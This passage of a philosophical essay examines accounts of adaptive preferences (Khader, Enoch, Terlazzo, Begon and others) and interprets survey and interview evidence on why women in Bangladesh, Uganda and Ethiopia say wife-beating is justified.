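Without food, the mother can have only the last two, so she chooses the marriage. Once the agency brings food, she keeps her daughter at home. Her choice has changed, but her ranking has not. Khader's definition requires a preference that is inconsistent with flourishing and that the person might change. Nothing in the mother's ranking is inconsistent with flourishing, and there is nothing in it to change. So if "preference" means a ranking, she doesn't have an adaptive preference by Khader's definition.

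Cudd's objection works less well when a person has two reasons for what she does. Suppose a woman thinks she deserves less food than her husband, and he would also beat her if she took more. It is rational for her to eat little. But if he moved out, she would still eat little because she would still think she deserved less, so changing the conditions may not be enough. Khader can fairly say that this woman's choice is rational and her preference is adaptive. The lay people surveyed in *Adaptive Preferences* also tended to find adaptation and rationality compatible.

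Cudd also thinks that Khader should have paid more attention to the difference between choice and preference. *The Importance of Disambiguating Adaptive States in Development Theory and Practice* (2020) takes up a similar problem. It supports Khader's general approach but proposes replacing the word "preferences" with "beliefs", "choices", "desires" and "values". In these terms, the mother has adapted only her choice, while the woman who thinks she deserves less food has adapted a belief about herself, and perhaps a value.

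The article treats adapted values as the most serious, because values are central to people's sense of who they are, and trying to change them can cause distress and weaken a person's agency. It adds that some values are sacred, meaning that a person violates them merely by weighing them against other goods. Sacred values are a problem for both Khader's definition and her practical advice. If a woman thinks it is wrong even to deliberate about her duty to obey her husband, an observer can hardly find out whether she would give it up after deliberating.

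### Should forced trade-offs count at all?

Jenson argues that forced trade-offs like the mother's aren't adaptive preferences. Jenson redefines adaptive preferences as psychological traits that cause people to make irrational or uninformed decisions, and so to perpetuate their own oppression. The mother is neither irrational nor uninformed. Jenson also gives two practical reasons for keeping her out of the category. The mother needs a different kind of help from someone whose judgement oppression has affected, and grouping them together risks a testimonial injustice. Officials who think the mother has an adaptive preference may not believe her when she says the problem is food.

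A defender of the broader category might reply that aid workers who see a ten-year-old bride don't know at first which kind of case they are dealing with, so a term that covers all the possible explanations is useful until they have asked. But the fact that a child is getting married is a good enough reason to ask, and they don't need to describe the mother's preferences before they know what these are.

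So it seems better to leave pure trade-offs out. But Jenson's own definition has a drawback. Fewer people would receive the diagnosis, but an outsider would have judged each of them irrational or uninformed, and critics find this ranking of minds insulting. The definition may also be too narrow. The woman who gives her health a weight of 0.05 might know all about HIV and reason flawlessly from her own weights. If years of neglect taught her that her health hardly matters, her preference is deformed, but it isn't clear that she is irrational or uninformed. Baber, who thinks most such women are choosing the least bad option with their preferences unchanged, would say there are very few people like her.

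### Are these preferences autonomous?

Khader avoids this kind of insult by denying that adaptive preferences are failures of autonomy. In Cudd's reconstruction, which she admits is oversimplified, Khader argues that because it is wrong or ineffective to tell people to abandon parts of their culture, their adaptive preferences can't be non-autonomous. Cudd objects that this draws a metaphysical conclusion from moral or practical premises. It would be like arguing that a patient can't have a disease because his employer would sack him if he did.

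Khader sometimes argues from consequences. In The Philosopher, she warns that if we think of oppressed people as lacking autonomy, we will probably conclude that poor women are bad judges of what should happen to them. That is a reason for officials to be careful about saying that these women lack autonomy, but the claim could still be true.

Khader's argument is stronger if it is about what officials would be entitled to do. She also writes that to call someone autonomous is to make a judgement about her moral status. Suppose that calling a woman's preference non-autonomous partly means that others owe it less deference. Then if we are sure that officials owe it full deference, we have a reason to deny that it is non-autonomous. On this understanding of autonomy, a moral premise can support the conclusion without fallacy. Cudd could reply that autonomy is a psychological capacity, and that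 how much deference people owe it is a further question. She and Khader would then disagree about what autonomy is, and Khader would need to defend her view.

Khader also has an argument that doesn't depend on consequences. In *Adaptive Preferences and Procedural Autonomy* (2009), she considers theories on which a preference is autonomous if the person formed or holds it in the right way, whatever its content. Using examples from development work, she argues that these theories don't pick out the preferences we intuitively regard as adaptive. Getting cases wrong counts against a theory however officials would use it. Khader concludes that we need a theory of the good to identify adaptive preferences. But she could be right that a lack of autonomy doesn't define them and still be wrong about particular people, since some of those whose preferences are bad for them may also lack autonomy. Rosa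 Terlazzo still defines adaptive preferences in terms of autonomy.

Cudd also worries that if autonomy isn't the problem, people with adaptive preferences have no skills of their own to improve and can't improve conditions in their community, so they will need outside help. This doesn't seem to follow. Redstockings, for example, denied that conditioning had damaged women's minds, and concluded that women should organise to make men change.

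## Which account of what is wrong with the preference insults its holder least?

A woman eats too little to stay healthy, although her household has more than enough food. Her husband and children don't need what she gives up, so she isn't choosing between her own health and theirs. Her society heavily penalizes women who don't make such sacrifices, and under that pressure she has come to value her own sacrifice and will defend it. *When are choices, actions, and consent based on adaptive preferences nonautonomous?* (Pettigrew 2024) takes this case from Khader.

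An outsider who thinks something is wrong with a deprived person's preference might mean that it isn't really hers, that it is bad for her, or only that it is poor evidence of what she is owed. These are different claims about her, and they would justify different responses.

### A preference that isn't hers

Telling someone that her preference isn't really hers sounds like the worst insult, but Terlazzo tries to avoid insulting the woman by looking at her options instead of her mind. On Terlazzo's account, a preference is autonomous if the person has kept it after reflecting on it with valuable alternatives open to her, even if what she prefers isn't itself valuable. If the woman had been able to eat full meals without punishment, and had still eaten little after thinking about it, Terlazzo would accept the preference as her own. If she never had that opportunity, her circumstances have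 left her insufficiently autonomous. This diagnosis doesn't imply that she reasons badly, or that no free person could live as she does.

This account supports giving a poor woman the options she lacks and seeing what she does. But it treats poor people's preferences as suspect more often than rich people's. A rich woman who diets has probably had alternatives and turned them down, so her preference has already been tested, while the poor woman's hasn't, even if she would have kept it with the same alternatives.

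In *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I* (2020), David Enoch attributes the fault to the preference's history. He thinks a preference is nonautonomous if injustice towards the person shaped it in the appropriate way, even if she endorses it. He is interested in consent. Someone who hands a robber his wallet doesn't give the robber a right to it, and Enoch criticises Mill for thinking that Mormon women's consent to polygamy is enough to rule out state intervention. On Enoch's view, satisfying a preference that injustice has shaped may do less for the woman's well-being, and other people have weaker reasons not to interfere.

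Enoch's criterion implies nothing about her intelligence. But it does imply that other people owe her choices less deference because somebody wronged her, and she might mind that more than an unflattering remark about her reasoning. Enoch partly answers this by separating two values that people call autonomy. Nonalienation is living by your own deep commitments, and sovereignty is having the last word. A paternalist who stops a weak-willed man from drinking may bring the man's life closer to his commitments while taking a decision away from him. So the woman's preference might not be fully her own, and the decision might still be hers to make. Enoch keeps his political conclusions tentative, partly for this reason.

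Pettigrew doubts that an unjust origin is enough to make a preference nonautonomous. He imagines a gay man in a homophobic society who likes to solve his problems alone. The man finds that he can't end the attacks and police intimidation by himself, so he grudgingly joins an activist group. Over time he comes to value working with others, and would now choose it even if he could succeed alone. Oppression shaped this preference, but Pettigrew hesitates to call it nonautonomous. The same would apply to any member of Redstockings who learned to like organising because no woman could change men on her own. Enoch could reply that oppression didn't shape these preferences "in the appropriate way", but he would have to explain what that way is.

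Pettigrew also suspects that Enoch's account is circular. Suppose a society offers women caring roles and men roles that reward self-interest, and everyone grows up wanting the role they get. Whether this society is oppressive depends partly on whether the women's preferences are adaptive in the bad way, which on Enoch's account depends on whether the society is oppressive. Enoch could avoid the circularity by appealing to rights that don't depend on what anyone wants. If only men may own land, for example, the society wrongs women however content they are. But then a reformer could demand land for women without mentioning their autonomy.

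### A preference that is bad for her

Khader's definition depends on whether a preference is consistent with basic flourishing. Eating too little harms a woman however well she reasons, so an outsider who says that her diet is bad for her isn't implying that she reasons worse than he does. He has a reason to talk to her about it, and perhaps to do more if she is starving, but he has to be right about what is good for her.

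Terlazzo (2018), in *Must Adaptive Preferences Be Prudentially Bad for Us?*, argues that an adaptive preference can be good for its holder by the standards she has at one time in her life and bad by those she has at another. Her argument relies on transformative experiences, which change what a person cares about. For example, a girl of fifteen might want to be a nurse, but her family marries her off instead. By forty she cares about her household above everything and has no wish to nurse. She has lost something important by the standards she had at fifteen, but her life may be going well by her present ones, and a place at a nursing college would be worth little to her now.

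This lets an outsider tell her that her family wronged her at fifteen without telling her that the life she values at forty is bad. He can leave her alone and still try to keep her daughter in school. The argument is convincing for careers, because much of a career's value to someone depends on what she cares about. It is less convincing for food, because a malnourished woman can become anaemic however much she values going without.

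### Requiring both faults

Khader doesn't count a preference as adaptive if the person would keep it in good conditions, because it would then really be hers. This is an odd exemption for a theory based on flourishing. If going hungry is bad for a woman, it is still bad for her when she has been offered enough food. The exemption makes sense if it matters whether she has chosen for herself, but that is a concern about autonomy, which Khader wanted to keep out of the definition.

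Terlazzo's account has the opposite problem, since it can include preferences that nobody needs to investigate. Someone who has never had a live alternative to wanting good health, for example, may not hold that preference autonomously. Terlazzo herself says that an account must "exclude preferences that have nothing to do with the political project", in a passage that Jessica Begon quotes in *Disability, Rationality, and Justice*.

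A mixed theory would deal with both problems by treating a preference as suspect only if it is both nonautonomous and incompatible with basic flourishing. Its defender still has to decide how good a person's alternatives must be for her preference to be autonomous. On a strict version, they must be genuinely valuable, and she must be able to recognise them and consider them seriously. On a permissive version, she need only think they are worth considering.

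Suppose a depressed man prefers not to seek help. He has seriously considered moving to another town, which would do him no good, but treatment has never struck him as a real possibility. His preference is suspect on the strict version, but on the permissive version it is his own, and outsiders should not scrutinise it even if they think all the options he considered are worthless. The strict version identifies more of the preferences that oppression has damaged, but it lets outsiders overrule people about which options are worth having. Someone who puts respect for agency first will choose the permissive version.

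The permissive version has a drawback. A woman who has carefully weighed staying with a violent husband against moving in with equally violent brothers has considered live alternatives, so her preference for staying would be beyond scrutiny. Outsiders could still offer her a safe house, though, because they can improve her options without finding anything wrong with her preference.

### A preference that is poor evidence

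In *What are Adaptive Preferences?*, Begon argues that the complaint about insult conflates two kinds of unreliability. A preference is "well-being adaptive" if the person formed it irrationally and it is a poor guide to her interests. It is "justice adaptive" if it is a poor guide to what she is entitled to, even if she formed it rationally. Some of the Bengal widows may have gone hungry so that their children could eat, because they cared more about the children or would need them later. Such a widow could be right about her own interests, but her satisfaction would still be no reason to treat the widowers first.

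Begon adds that a welfarist can't make this distinction. If people's interests directly determine what they are owed, then anyone who is right about her interests is also right about her entitlements. To make the distinction, one has to think, as Nussbaum does, that people are entitled to certain opportunities whether or not they feel the lack of them.

An invented example shows how a sincere and sensible answer can be poor evidence. Suppose that 95 of every 100 women on a fair wage say they accept it, and so do 90 of every 100 women on an unfair wage. An official who thinks a kiln is equally likely to pay a fair or an unfair wage asks one worker, and she says she accepts hers. The probability that her wage is fair is now

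95 / (95 + 90) ≈ 0.51

so he has learned almost nothing. If only 20 of every 100 women accepted an unfair wage, the same answer would have raised the probability to about 0.83. He doesn't need to know whether she has adapted, is afraid of the owner or is being polite, because his conclusion depends only on how often women accept each kind of wage.

He also has no reason to discount her complaints. With the original figures, 5 of every 100 women complain about a fair wage and 10 about an unfair one, so a complaint raises the probability that the wage is unfair from one half to two thirds. Officials who stop listening to poor women because the women are too easily satisfied are therefore making a mistake.

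Begon later argued that we should not classify either people or their preferences as adaptive or not. A woman's choices and apparent satisfaction may be misleading, but what she says she would choose if she had other options may still be reliable. This is a good reply to the complaint that a diagnosis makes it pointless to ask her anything, since it gives the official a reason to ask what she would choose if she had those options.

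Begon thinks that all adaptive preferences are nonautonomous, but says that when such a preference is a rational response to injustice, the fault lies in the person's circumstances and not in her capacities. Well-being adaptive preferences are irrational, but she thinks nearly everyone has some, because nearly everyone prefers some things for reasons hidden from them. The diagnosis is less insulting if the person making it believes that he has such preferences too.

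Even so, Begon doesn't escape the charge completely. Capability theorists also consult people's preferences to decide what everyone is owed. Begon contrasts a celibate monk, who sees the value of having the opportunity for sex but forgoes it, with an asexual person who thinks her life is flourishing and that the opportunity is unimportant. Only the asexual person's opinion challenges the inclusion of sexual satisfaction on a list of what everyone is owed, and a theorist has to either remove the item or find a reason to set aside her opinion.

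An official might reasonably discount a widow's contentment by explaining what caused it. But a woman who argues that wives shouldn't own land is offering reasons, and he doesn't answer them by describing her upbringing. Calling her view mistaken and saying why is more respectful than calling it poor evidence, which treats it as a symptom of her upbringing.

For wages, clinics and clean water, the claim about evidence still seems the least insulting diagnosis, and it is usually all an official needs. He can raise Jayamma's pay without trying to change what she thinks about it. But this diagnosis doesn't help the woman who eats too little. Her household already has the food, so she won't eat more just because the state disregards her contentment when it decides what to provide. Anyone who wants to help her has to be willing to say that going hungry is bad for her. That is blunter than saying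 her preference isn't her own, but it is easier for her to argue with.

### Choices, beliefs, desires and values

*The Importance of Disambiguating Adaptive States in Development Theory and Practice* distinguishes between adapted choices, beliefs, desires and values. Any of the four could explain why a woman eats little, and what someone should say to her depends partly on which it is. If she is hungry and eats little only because her husband gets angry when she takes more, she has adapted her choice and needs protection from him. She may instead believe that women need much less food than they do, or she may have lost her appetite after years of small meals. Or she may value going without because she thinks good mothers do so and is proud of being one.

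A nurse can correct the belief by telling her how much food a woman needs. If she accepts this, she can eat more and still care about everything she cared about before. But if someone persuades her that a good mother needn't go without, she may have to decide that thirty years of sacrifice were for nothing, and may be torn between her new value and the old one. According to the article, anyone deciding whether and how to intervene should take this conflict into account. Kandiyoti's older women, who had already made sacrifices for a position that no longer existed, show how much women can lose when the rules change, even if nobody sets out to change their values.

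Starting with the woman's beliefs is also more respectful, because the nurse treats her as someone who will know what to do with a fact. The nurse may even be able to appeal to the woman's devotion to her children instead of attacking it. If the woman is pregnant, for example, the nurse can tell her that the baby needs her to eat.

Some beliefs are harder to correct, and a table of calories won't refute "I deserve less than my husband". *Adaptive preferences in medicine* recommends trying to understand how a patient's preference came to make sense to her, given the life she had long before she reached the clinic, rather than judging it in isolation. That would help a doctor find out what has adapted, but a preference that makes sense to a patient can still be making her ill.

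### What ordinary people think of a woman who stays

In *Adaptive Preferences*, Chakrabarty and nine colleagues tested whether people without philosophical training draw the insulting conclusion that someone who has adapted can't think straight or that her views aren't her own. They gave people a story about a woman who endures domestic violence and asked about her attitudes, what she ought to do and who was to blame. People found adaptation compatible with being rational and free, and they tended to see the woman's attitudes as a reflection of who she was. So most ordinary people don't seem to draw the insulting conclusion. This counts against the idea that the insult is part of what the concept means, although officials and researchers may still use the concept insultingly.

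The researchers also changed the story's cultural setting, which made no difference to the answers. This is mildly reassuring, since people might have diagnosed selectively, calling a foreign woman a dupe but excusing one from their own society. But the respondents' gender and politics affected their attitudes, so there is no single lay view to appeal to.

There was also some tendency to blame the victim. Someone who thinks a woman stayed freely and for her own reasons may find it easier to hold her responsible for what happened next, so crediting her with agency isn't always kind. An observer can avoid blaming her by remembering that even if she chose rationally among terrible options, someone else forced that choice on her.

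Demaree-Cotton and Sommers (2022) found a related pattern in judgements about consent to sex, medical treatment and police entry. People were less likely to accept consent as valid if the person giving it lacked the capacity to decide autonomously, but not if the person had that capacity and didn't use it. Enoch and Begon both call preferences nonautonomous without denying that the person has the capacity. An official who hears the word may well think they are denying it, and conclude that he can disregard what the person agrees to. This is a practical reason to avoid the word, even if Enoch and Begon use it correctly.

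Surveys like these can show what people understand by "adapted" or "free", but not whether a particular woman is free or what anyone owes her. Respondents know only what is in the story, and they may mean different things by the same answer. One may call the woman free because nobody has locked her in, and another because she has thought about leaving and decided against it. Gaitán, Aguiar and Viciana (2024), in *The Experimental Turn in Moral and Political Philosophy*, report that some researchers have responded to the limitations of vignettes and surveys by letting participants explain themselves at greater length. That would help distinguish these two reasons. But people who judge a violent marriage have usually grown up with norms about marriage, and may have learned from those norms to see a wife's staying as her free choice.

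## What do women mean when they say wife-beating is justified?

Wives have also answered surveys about these norms, and many seem to approve of the violence. The Demographic and Health Surveys (DHS), which interview large national samples in poorer countries, ask whether a husband is "justified in hitting or beating his wife" in five situations, usually if she goes out without telling him, neglects the children, argues with him, refuses to have sex with him or burns the food. In some countries most women say yes to at least one. Anyone who agrees with Narayan that the "dupe of patriarchy" is a fiction has to explain what else these women could mean.

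### How many women say yes

*Attitudes towards domestic violence in 49 low- and middle-income countries* (Sardinha and Nájera Catalán, 2018) compared national surveys from 2005 to 2017. On average across the countries, 41% of women and 32% of men thought wife-beating was justified in at least one situation. The share of women who thought so ranged from 2% in the Dominican Republic to 92% in Guinea, and women were more likely than men to think so in 36 of the 49 countries.

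The oldest of these surveys date from about twenty years ago, and approval has since fallen a little in at least one country. In Bangladesh, the share of women who said wife-beating was justified was 31.3% in 2007, 31.9% in 2011 and 28.7% in 2014 (Biswas, Rahman and colleagues, 2017, *Women's opinion on the justification of physical spousal violence*). *Married Women's Attitude toward Intimate Partner Violence* reports 25.6% for 2019. Surveys in Bangladesh haven't always asked about the same lapses, so changes in the questions may explain part of the fall.

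These totals include women who think wife-beating is justified in only one of the situations surveyed as well as those who think it is justified in all of them. *Spatial clustering of domestic violence attitudes toward women in Ghana* reports that 31% of Ghanaian women approved in at least one situation, but only 23% approved if the wife neglected the children and 9% if she burned the food.

If women approve because they have had to get used to violence, those whose husbands beat them should approve more often. *Spousal Violence in Bangladesh* reports that 86% of rural women who had suffered violence from their husbands agreed that it was sometimes justified, against 73% of those who had not. In the towns the figures were 64% and 45%. This fits the idea of adaptation, but husbands may also beat their wives more in families where everyone already approves. And most of the rural women who had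 never suffered such violence approved of it too, as did about a third of the men in the 49 countries, though neither group can have been adapting to their own beatings.

### Four ways to hear a yes

A woman who says yes may believe that a husband has the right to punish his wife. She may instead be telling the interviewer what people in her village think. Or she may be choosing a safe answer because she sees no point in disagreeing or is afraid to. She may also be guessing what the question means. The question gives no reason for the wife going out, so the woman has to imagine one before she can answer.

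She is not expressing a preference for being beaten in any of these cases. A driver who thinks speeding fines are justified would still rather not pay one. A 30-year-old Bangladeshi villager told an interviewer that "every woman should possess an inner fear" of her husband's beatings, so that she would live in a way that avoided them. She seems to have internalised the norm about as thoroughly as anyone could, but she still assumes that wives don't want to be beaten.

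She may, however, prefer to live under a rule that lets husbands punish disobedience. If subordination has taught her to want that, her preference may be deformed. But answering yes is evidence of such a preference only if she accepts the norm herself, and even then it is not conclusive, since people can believe in a rule and wish it were different.

The four interpretations predict different answers. If a woman is guessing why the wife went out, she should change her answer when she learns the reason. If she is reporting the local rule, she may change it when someone asks for her own opinion. If she is being careful about what she says, she should say yes less often when nobody can tell how she answered. If she holds the norm herself, she should still say yes in all three cases, at least when she thinks the wife is to blame.

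### Telling people why the wife did it

*A Survey Experiment of Women's Attitudes About Intimate Partner Violence Against Women* (Yount, Halim and colleagues, 2012) tested the effect of missing information in six villages in Bangladesh. The researchers interviewed 496 women in private and randomly assigned each woman one of three sets of questions. The first set used the wording of the 2007 national survey, which asked about disobeying elders instead of burning food and gave no reasons for the wife's behaviour. The second described lapses the researchers call unintended, such as a wife rushing to her parents' house without telling her husband because she has heard that her mother is very ill. The third described wilful lapses, such as a wife going to her parents' house "just for fun".

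Women's answers depended heavily on whether the wife's lapse was wilful. After adjustment for small differences between the groups, the probability that a woman thought a beating justified ranged across the lapses from .01 to .08 when they were unintended and from .40 to .70 when they were wilful. With the standard wording, it ranged from .38 to .57. Of the women who heard about wilful lapses, 79% approved of a beating for at least one of them and 31% for all five.

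Tsai, Kakuhikire and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring personal beliefs and perceived norms about intimate partner violence*, ran a similar experiment with 1,334 men and women in rural Uganda. They replaced disobeying elders with failing to prepare the husband's meal on time. On average, people approved of a beating for 0.77 of the five lapses when the lapses were unintended, 2.74 when they were wilful and 1.26 with the standard wording. The table shows the unadjusted percentages who approved in each experiment.

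| Lapse | Bangladesh: unintended | Bangladesh: standard wording | Bangladesh: wilful | Uganda: unintended | Uganda: standard wording | Uganda: wilful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goes out without telling him | 8 | 46 | 48 | 21 | 23 | 41 |
| Neglects the children | 2 | 44 | 65 | 13 | 21 | 62 |
| Argues with him (in Uganda, in public) | 1 | 50 | 59 | 19 | 33 | 67 |
| Refuses sex | 1 | 37 | 38 | 14 | 17 | 38 |
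| Disobeys elders | 1 | 57 | 68 | not asked | not asked | not asked |
| Meal not ready on time | not asked | not asked | not asked | 10 | 32 | 67 |

The percentages for Bangladesh add up to means of 0.13 for unintended lapses, 2.78 for wilful ones and 2.34 with the standard wording, which can be compared with Uganda's means. The two places hardly differ when the wife is clearly at fault. But someone who asked only the standard question would have concluded that the Bangladeshi villagers were almost twice as approving as the Ugandans.

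A rough calculation shows how guessing could produce this result. Suppose that everyone who hears the standard question imagines either the wife with an excuse or the wilful one, and then answers as people do when an interviewer describes that wife to them. If s is the share who imagine the wilful wife, then

standard mean = s × wilful mean + (1 − s) × unintended mean.

For Bangladesh this gives 2.34 = 2.78s + 0.13(1 − s), so s is about 0.83. For Uganda, 1.26 = 2.74s + 0.77(1 − s), so s is about 0.25. On this assumption, most of the Bangladeshi women took the question to be about a wife who was at fault, and most of the Ugandans did not. The calculation does not account for women who were being careful, and the Ugandan sample included men, but it suggests that national surveys may partly measure what people assume about wives who go out, not only what they think of husbands who hit them.

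Small changes in how interviewers ask may also matter. With the standard wording, 67% of the women in the six villages approved of wife-beating in at least one situation, about twice the national figure for 2007 or 2011. The villages were poor and somewhat conservative, which could account for some of the gap. But the researchers' questionnaire also included a follow-up beginning "If you had to choose", which may have led some women to say yes when they would otherwise have said that it depends.

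### What critics of the diagnosis still have to explain

Both experiments support the complaint about misdescription. An analyst who takes every yes as acceptance of violence will misdescribe many women who were imagining a wife at fault when they answered. Almost no women in Bangladesh thought a husband was justified in beating a wife who had a good excuse, so women there don't seem to believe that husbands may do as they please.

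But the same women approved of beating quite often even when the researchers removed the ambiguity. The probability of approval was still .40 for a wife who "refuses to have sex with him whenever she is not in the mood", a description that gives her reason for refusing. It was .70 for a wife who ignores her mother-in-law's order to sweep the yard and chats with a neighbour. If these women were sincere, many of them accepted a norm that allows husbands to enforce obedience with violence.

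The word "unintended" makes the results look more reassuring than they are. Two of the excused wives act intentionally. One refuses sex because she has a fever and stomach pains, and the other argues with a lazy husband because the family is running out of food. The researchers varied whether the wife had a good enough reason, so women in the villages seem to have judged the wife before the husband. When they decided that she was to blame, many thought that he could hit her.

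Tsai and colleagues treat the effect of context mainly as a problem of measurement. Perrin, Marsh and colleagues (2019), in *Social norms and beliefs about gender based violence scale*, are less worried about the standard questions, which they think have generally worked well. They point out that people in many poorer countries regard wife-beating as discipline, and that whether they accept it depends on what the wife did, who hits her and how severely. If so, people who change their answers when these details change may be applying one rule consistently. An interviewer who left out the details would measure approval poorly, even though the people interviewed held a real rule.

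Critics could reply that women who heard about wilful lapses were still reporting the local rule or giving a safe answer. Yount and colleagues can't rule this out. Fear can't have made women say yes to everything, because they readily said no when the wife had an excuse. But if the local rule also forbids beating a wife who has an excuse, women could safely say no in that case, while saying no about the wilful wife would be riskier. A woman who privately rejected the whole rule could therefore have given the same answers as one who believed in it.

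The Ugandan experiment provides some evidence on this, because Tsai and colleagues also asked how many other people in the village would agree with each statement. With the standard wording, 34% thought that most of their neighbours would approve of beating a wife who went out without permission, but only 23% approved themselves. So at least some people disapproved even though they thought most of their neighbours would approve. Among people asked about a wife who wilfully failed to prepare a meal on time, 67% approved of beating her and 58% thought that most of the village would. At least 9% of that group therefore approved without thinking that most of the village would. They weren't simply repeating what they took to be the village's view, although the figures don't show how many of them were women.

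Men's answers also make it hard to explain every yes as a report of a shared rule. If men and women in Guinea were all describing the same rule, their answers would probably be similar, but 92% of women and only 66% of men approved. Men may be more embarrassed to admit that they approve, or women may have more reason to fear the consequences of saying no.

### When interviewers asked again

Longer interviews show that each of the four interpretations is true of at least one person. Researchers in the Bangladeshi project held cognitive interviews, in which they asked people the survey questions and then asked how they had understood and answered them. One woman of 40 first reported the social rule, saying that a husband was right to beat his wife because society had set things up that way. When the interviewer asked for her own opinion, she replied, "No, it is not right." Another woman, in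 her late thirties, asked what use her opinion was if she made a mistake and her husband beat her: "can I do anything about that?"

A 29-year-old woman said it would be wrong to beat wives for leaving the house, because they go out only when something is urgent, not for fun. But she said most people would assume that the wife hadn't asked permission and would say that the husband had done the right thing. A 19-year-old with seven years of schooling, by contrast, said that a husband beats his wife for her faults and mistakes, and "this he does rightly". She gave no sign that she was describing anyone's view but her own.

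Sato (2012), in *Familial power and women's contradictory responses to attitudinal questions*, analysed interviews with 48 women from the project. When the interviewer asked whether it was right for a husband to beat his wife, 38 simply said no and eight said no with some clarification. But 36 of the 48 changed their answer from no to yes once the interviewer described particular situations. Sato, Yount and Schuler (2015), in *Familial Power and Women's Contradictory Responses to Attitudinal Questions*, likewise report that most women switched at least once.

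Sato explains these changes by what the sociologist Aafke Komter calls latent power, in which someone with less power disagrees with the dominant norm but does not try to change anything, so no conflict appears. Sato concludes that most of the women do not seem to have been reporting their own attitudes. Some of the quotations support this. A 38-year-old woman said that beating was never justified, but that husbands did it anyway. Others blamed their husbands' lack of education or said that the law allowed it, and several seem to have been saying that violence was inevitable, not that it was right.

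However, the direction of the changes doesn't fit Sato's explanation well. If power made women hide their disapproval, one would expect them to say a cautious yes first and no later, after some encouragement. The woman of 40 did this, but most women said no first and yes later. They may have begun with the answer they thought an educated visitor wanted. Or they may not have contradicted themselves, just as people who say that lying is wrong can still approve of lying to arrange a surprise party. The method also made changes more likely, since interviewers in one of the villages described four of the situations in three versions each, which gave a woman many chances to find a case where she approved.

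Schuler, Lenzi and Yount (2011), in *Justification of intimate partner violence in rural Bangladesh*, also found that more people justified violence when interviewers added context, and concluded that the standard questions may understate approval. This is a problem for critics who think better questions would make the approval disappear. But most people in those interviews and group discussions also thought that violence often went beyond what society allowed and that something should be done to stop it. The standard questions can't detect this because they ask only whether the husband is ever justified.

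Schuler, Yount and Lenzi (2012) report in *Justification of Wife Beating in Rural Bangladesh* that both men and women often responded as if the interviewer were asking about their own behaviour. A woman who thinks she is being asked whether she neglects her children might agree that neglect deserves punishment to say that she looks after hers. A few women said that their opinion did not matter. Men were more likely than women to say they shared the community's views, as one would expect if the women had more reason to disagree with those views.

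An earlier study in six Bangladeshi villages, *Women's acceptance of intimate partner violence within marriage in rural Bangladesh* (Schuler and Islam, 2008), compared a survey with 110 long interviews and 14 group discussions. An extremely high proportion of women in the survey said a husband's violence was acceptable. In the interviews, most of the abused women had resigned themselves to a certain amount of violence but did not condone it, and many wanted the men punished, some harshly. These women resemble Vasanti, who could have called the violence acceptable in a survey while wanting it to stop.

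### Hiding the answer from the interviewer

Researchers can reduce the pressure to give a safe answer by preventing the interviewer from knowing what each person thinks. Gibson, Gurmu and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Hidden Support for Physical Intimate Partner Violence*, did this with a list experiment in rural Ethiopia. Interviewers read some people four statements about women in marriage, on topics such as education and working in the city, and asked only how many were acceptable. Others heard the same four plus a fifth, "to sometimes be beaten by a husband". Suppose people accepted an average of 2.30 statements from the shorter list and 2.56 from the longer one. Because the lists were assigned at random, the difference of 0.26 would mean that about 26% of people found the beating acceptable.

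When interviewers asked openly, 20% of women said that a beating was sometimes acceptable, while the list gave an estimate of 26%. For men the figures were 15% and 32%. Neither difference was statistically significant. But if many women had been saying yes only to be safe, the list estimate for women should have been lower than the open one, and it was slightly higher.

This is weak evidence against the idea that women overstate their approval. Only 162 people, men and women, answered openly, and only about half of them heard the statement about beating. The true figure for women could plausibly have been anywhere from 8% to 32% with open questioning and from 13% to 39% with the list, so the experiment could have missed quite a large overstatement. The statement was also about beating in general. In the 2016 national survey, 63% of Ethiopian women said wife-beating was justifiable. The experiment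 covered only one rural district, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but we would expect such a gap if many women reject beating in general and accept it for particular lapses, as Sato's interviewees did.

Among people with three years of schooling or less, approval rose from 16% when interviewers asked openly to 40% with the list, a significant difference. These people seem to have been hiding approval rather than disapproval. Wife-beating is illegal in Ethiopia, and the share of men in the region who openly justified it had fallen from 81% to 28% in less than five years. Some men may have changed their minds that fast, but others may only have learned what to tell an interviewer. The answer people consider safe evidently depends on whether they worry more about their neighbours or the interviewer.

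Young women in Bangladesh may be in a similar position. Asadullah, De Cao and colleagues report that only 5% of the adolescent girls in their study accepted partner violence when an interviewer asked directly. They may have grown up with different norms from their mothers, or they may know which answer sounds modern.

Perrin and colleagues instead ask separately about a person's own beliefs and about what influential people, such as parents and religious leaders, expect. They tested their questions, one group of which deals with a husband's right to use violence, on 602 people in Somalia and South Sudan. Asking separately should help a woman give her own view if she would otherwise report the local rule because she thinks that is what the interviewer wants to know. It helps less with a woman who is afraid to say that she disagrees.

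### Had the women met another code?

Baber attributes the survey answers to normative ignorance, so her explanation applies only to women who sincerely hold the norm because they know no other moral code. The women who were guessing, reporting or being careful when they answered may know of other codes and prefer them.

If ignorance is the main cause, approval should be less common among women who have had more contact with other ways of living. Some of the evidence fits. In the 49 countries, higher female literacy predicted lower approval among women. In the Bangladeshi group that heard about wilful lapses, 27% of the women who never approved listened to the radio and 70% had gone to school, compared with 2% and 56% of those who approved every time. Yount and colleagues think Kandiyoti's model would also predict this, since it links internalisation to a lack of other opportunities.

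Other comparisons within the same group don't fit so well. Women who always approved of beating were about as likely to watch television (46%) as women who never approved (48%), and more likely to belong to a community organisation (50% against 42%). Only 50 women always approved and 33 never did, so none of these figures is strong evidence. They also don't show that the radio changed anyone's mind, since a woman whose family lets her go to school and listen to the radio may have grown up among people who already disapproved of beating.

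The interviews are a more serious problem for Baber. Each village had a school nearby and at least one organisation offering services such as legal advice, loans or health care. A woman of 39 said that the modern generation thought beating was never justified, and that people who approved were sticking with "outdated ideas". Women who said that society had "set it up like this" also seem to have understood that society could set things up differently. Such women know of more than one code, even if they have never lived under another. Baber could reply that hearing about a code isn't enough to be properly informed, but we might then be tempted to count a woman as informed only when she stops approving.

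Baber's general picture of poor women as rational choosers fits many of these women better than her explanation of the surveys does. A woman who can't stop her husband from hitting her gains little by telling a stranger that he is wrong, and may be worse off if he finds out. She doesn't have to be ignorant of anything to give the answer that avoids trouble, and she can still prefer a marriage without violence to all her other options.

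That leaves the women who know that other people reject wife-beating, can speak freely, and still approve of it when the wife is at fault. Some of them have probably internalised the norm, and Baber and Narayan would both be wrong to deny this. But approval alone doesn't show what a woman would choose. As Kandiyoti's model suggests, a mother-in-law may approve of beating a disobedient young wife because the rule gives the older woman authority in the house. An interviewer could learn more by asking each woman which rule she would want in her own daughter's marriage, where she has less to gain from the wife's obedience.

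## Are disabled people's reports of good lives wrongly explained away?

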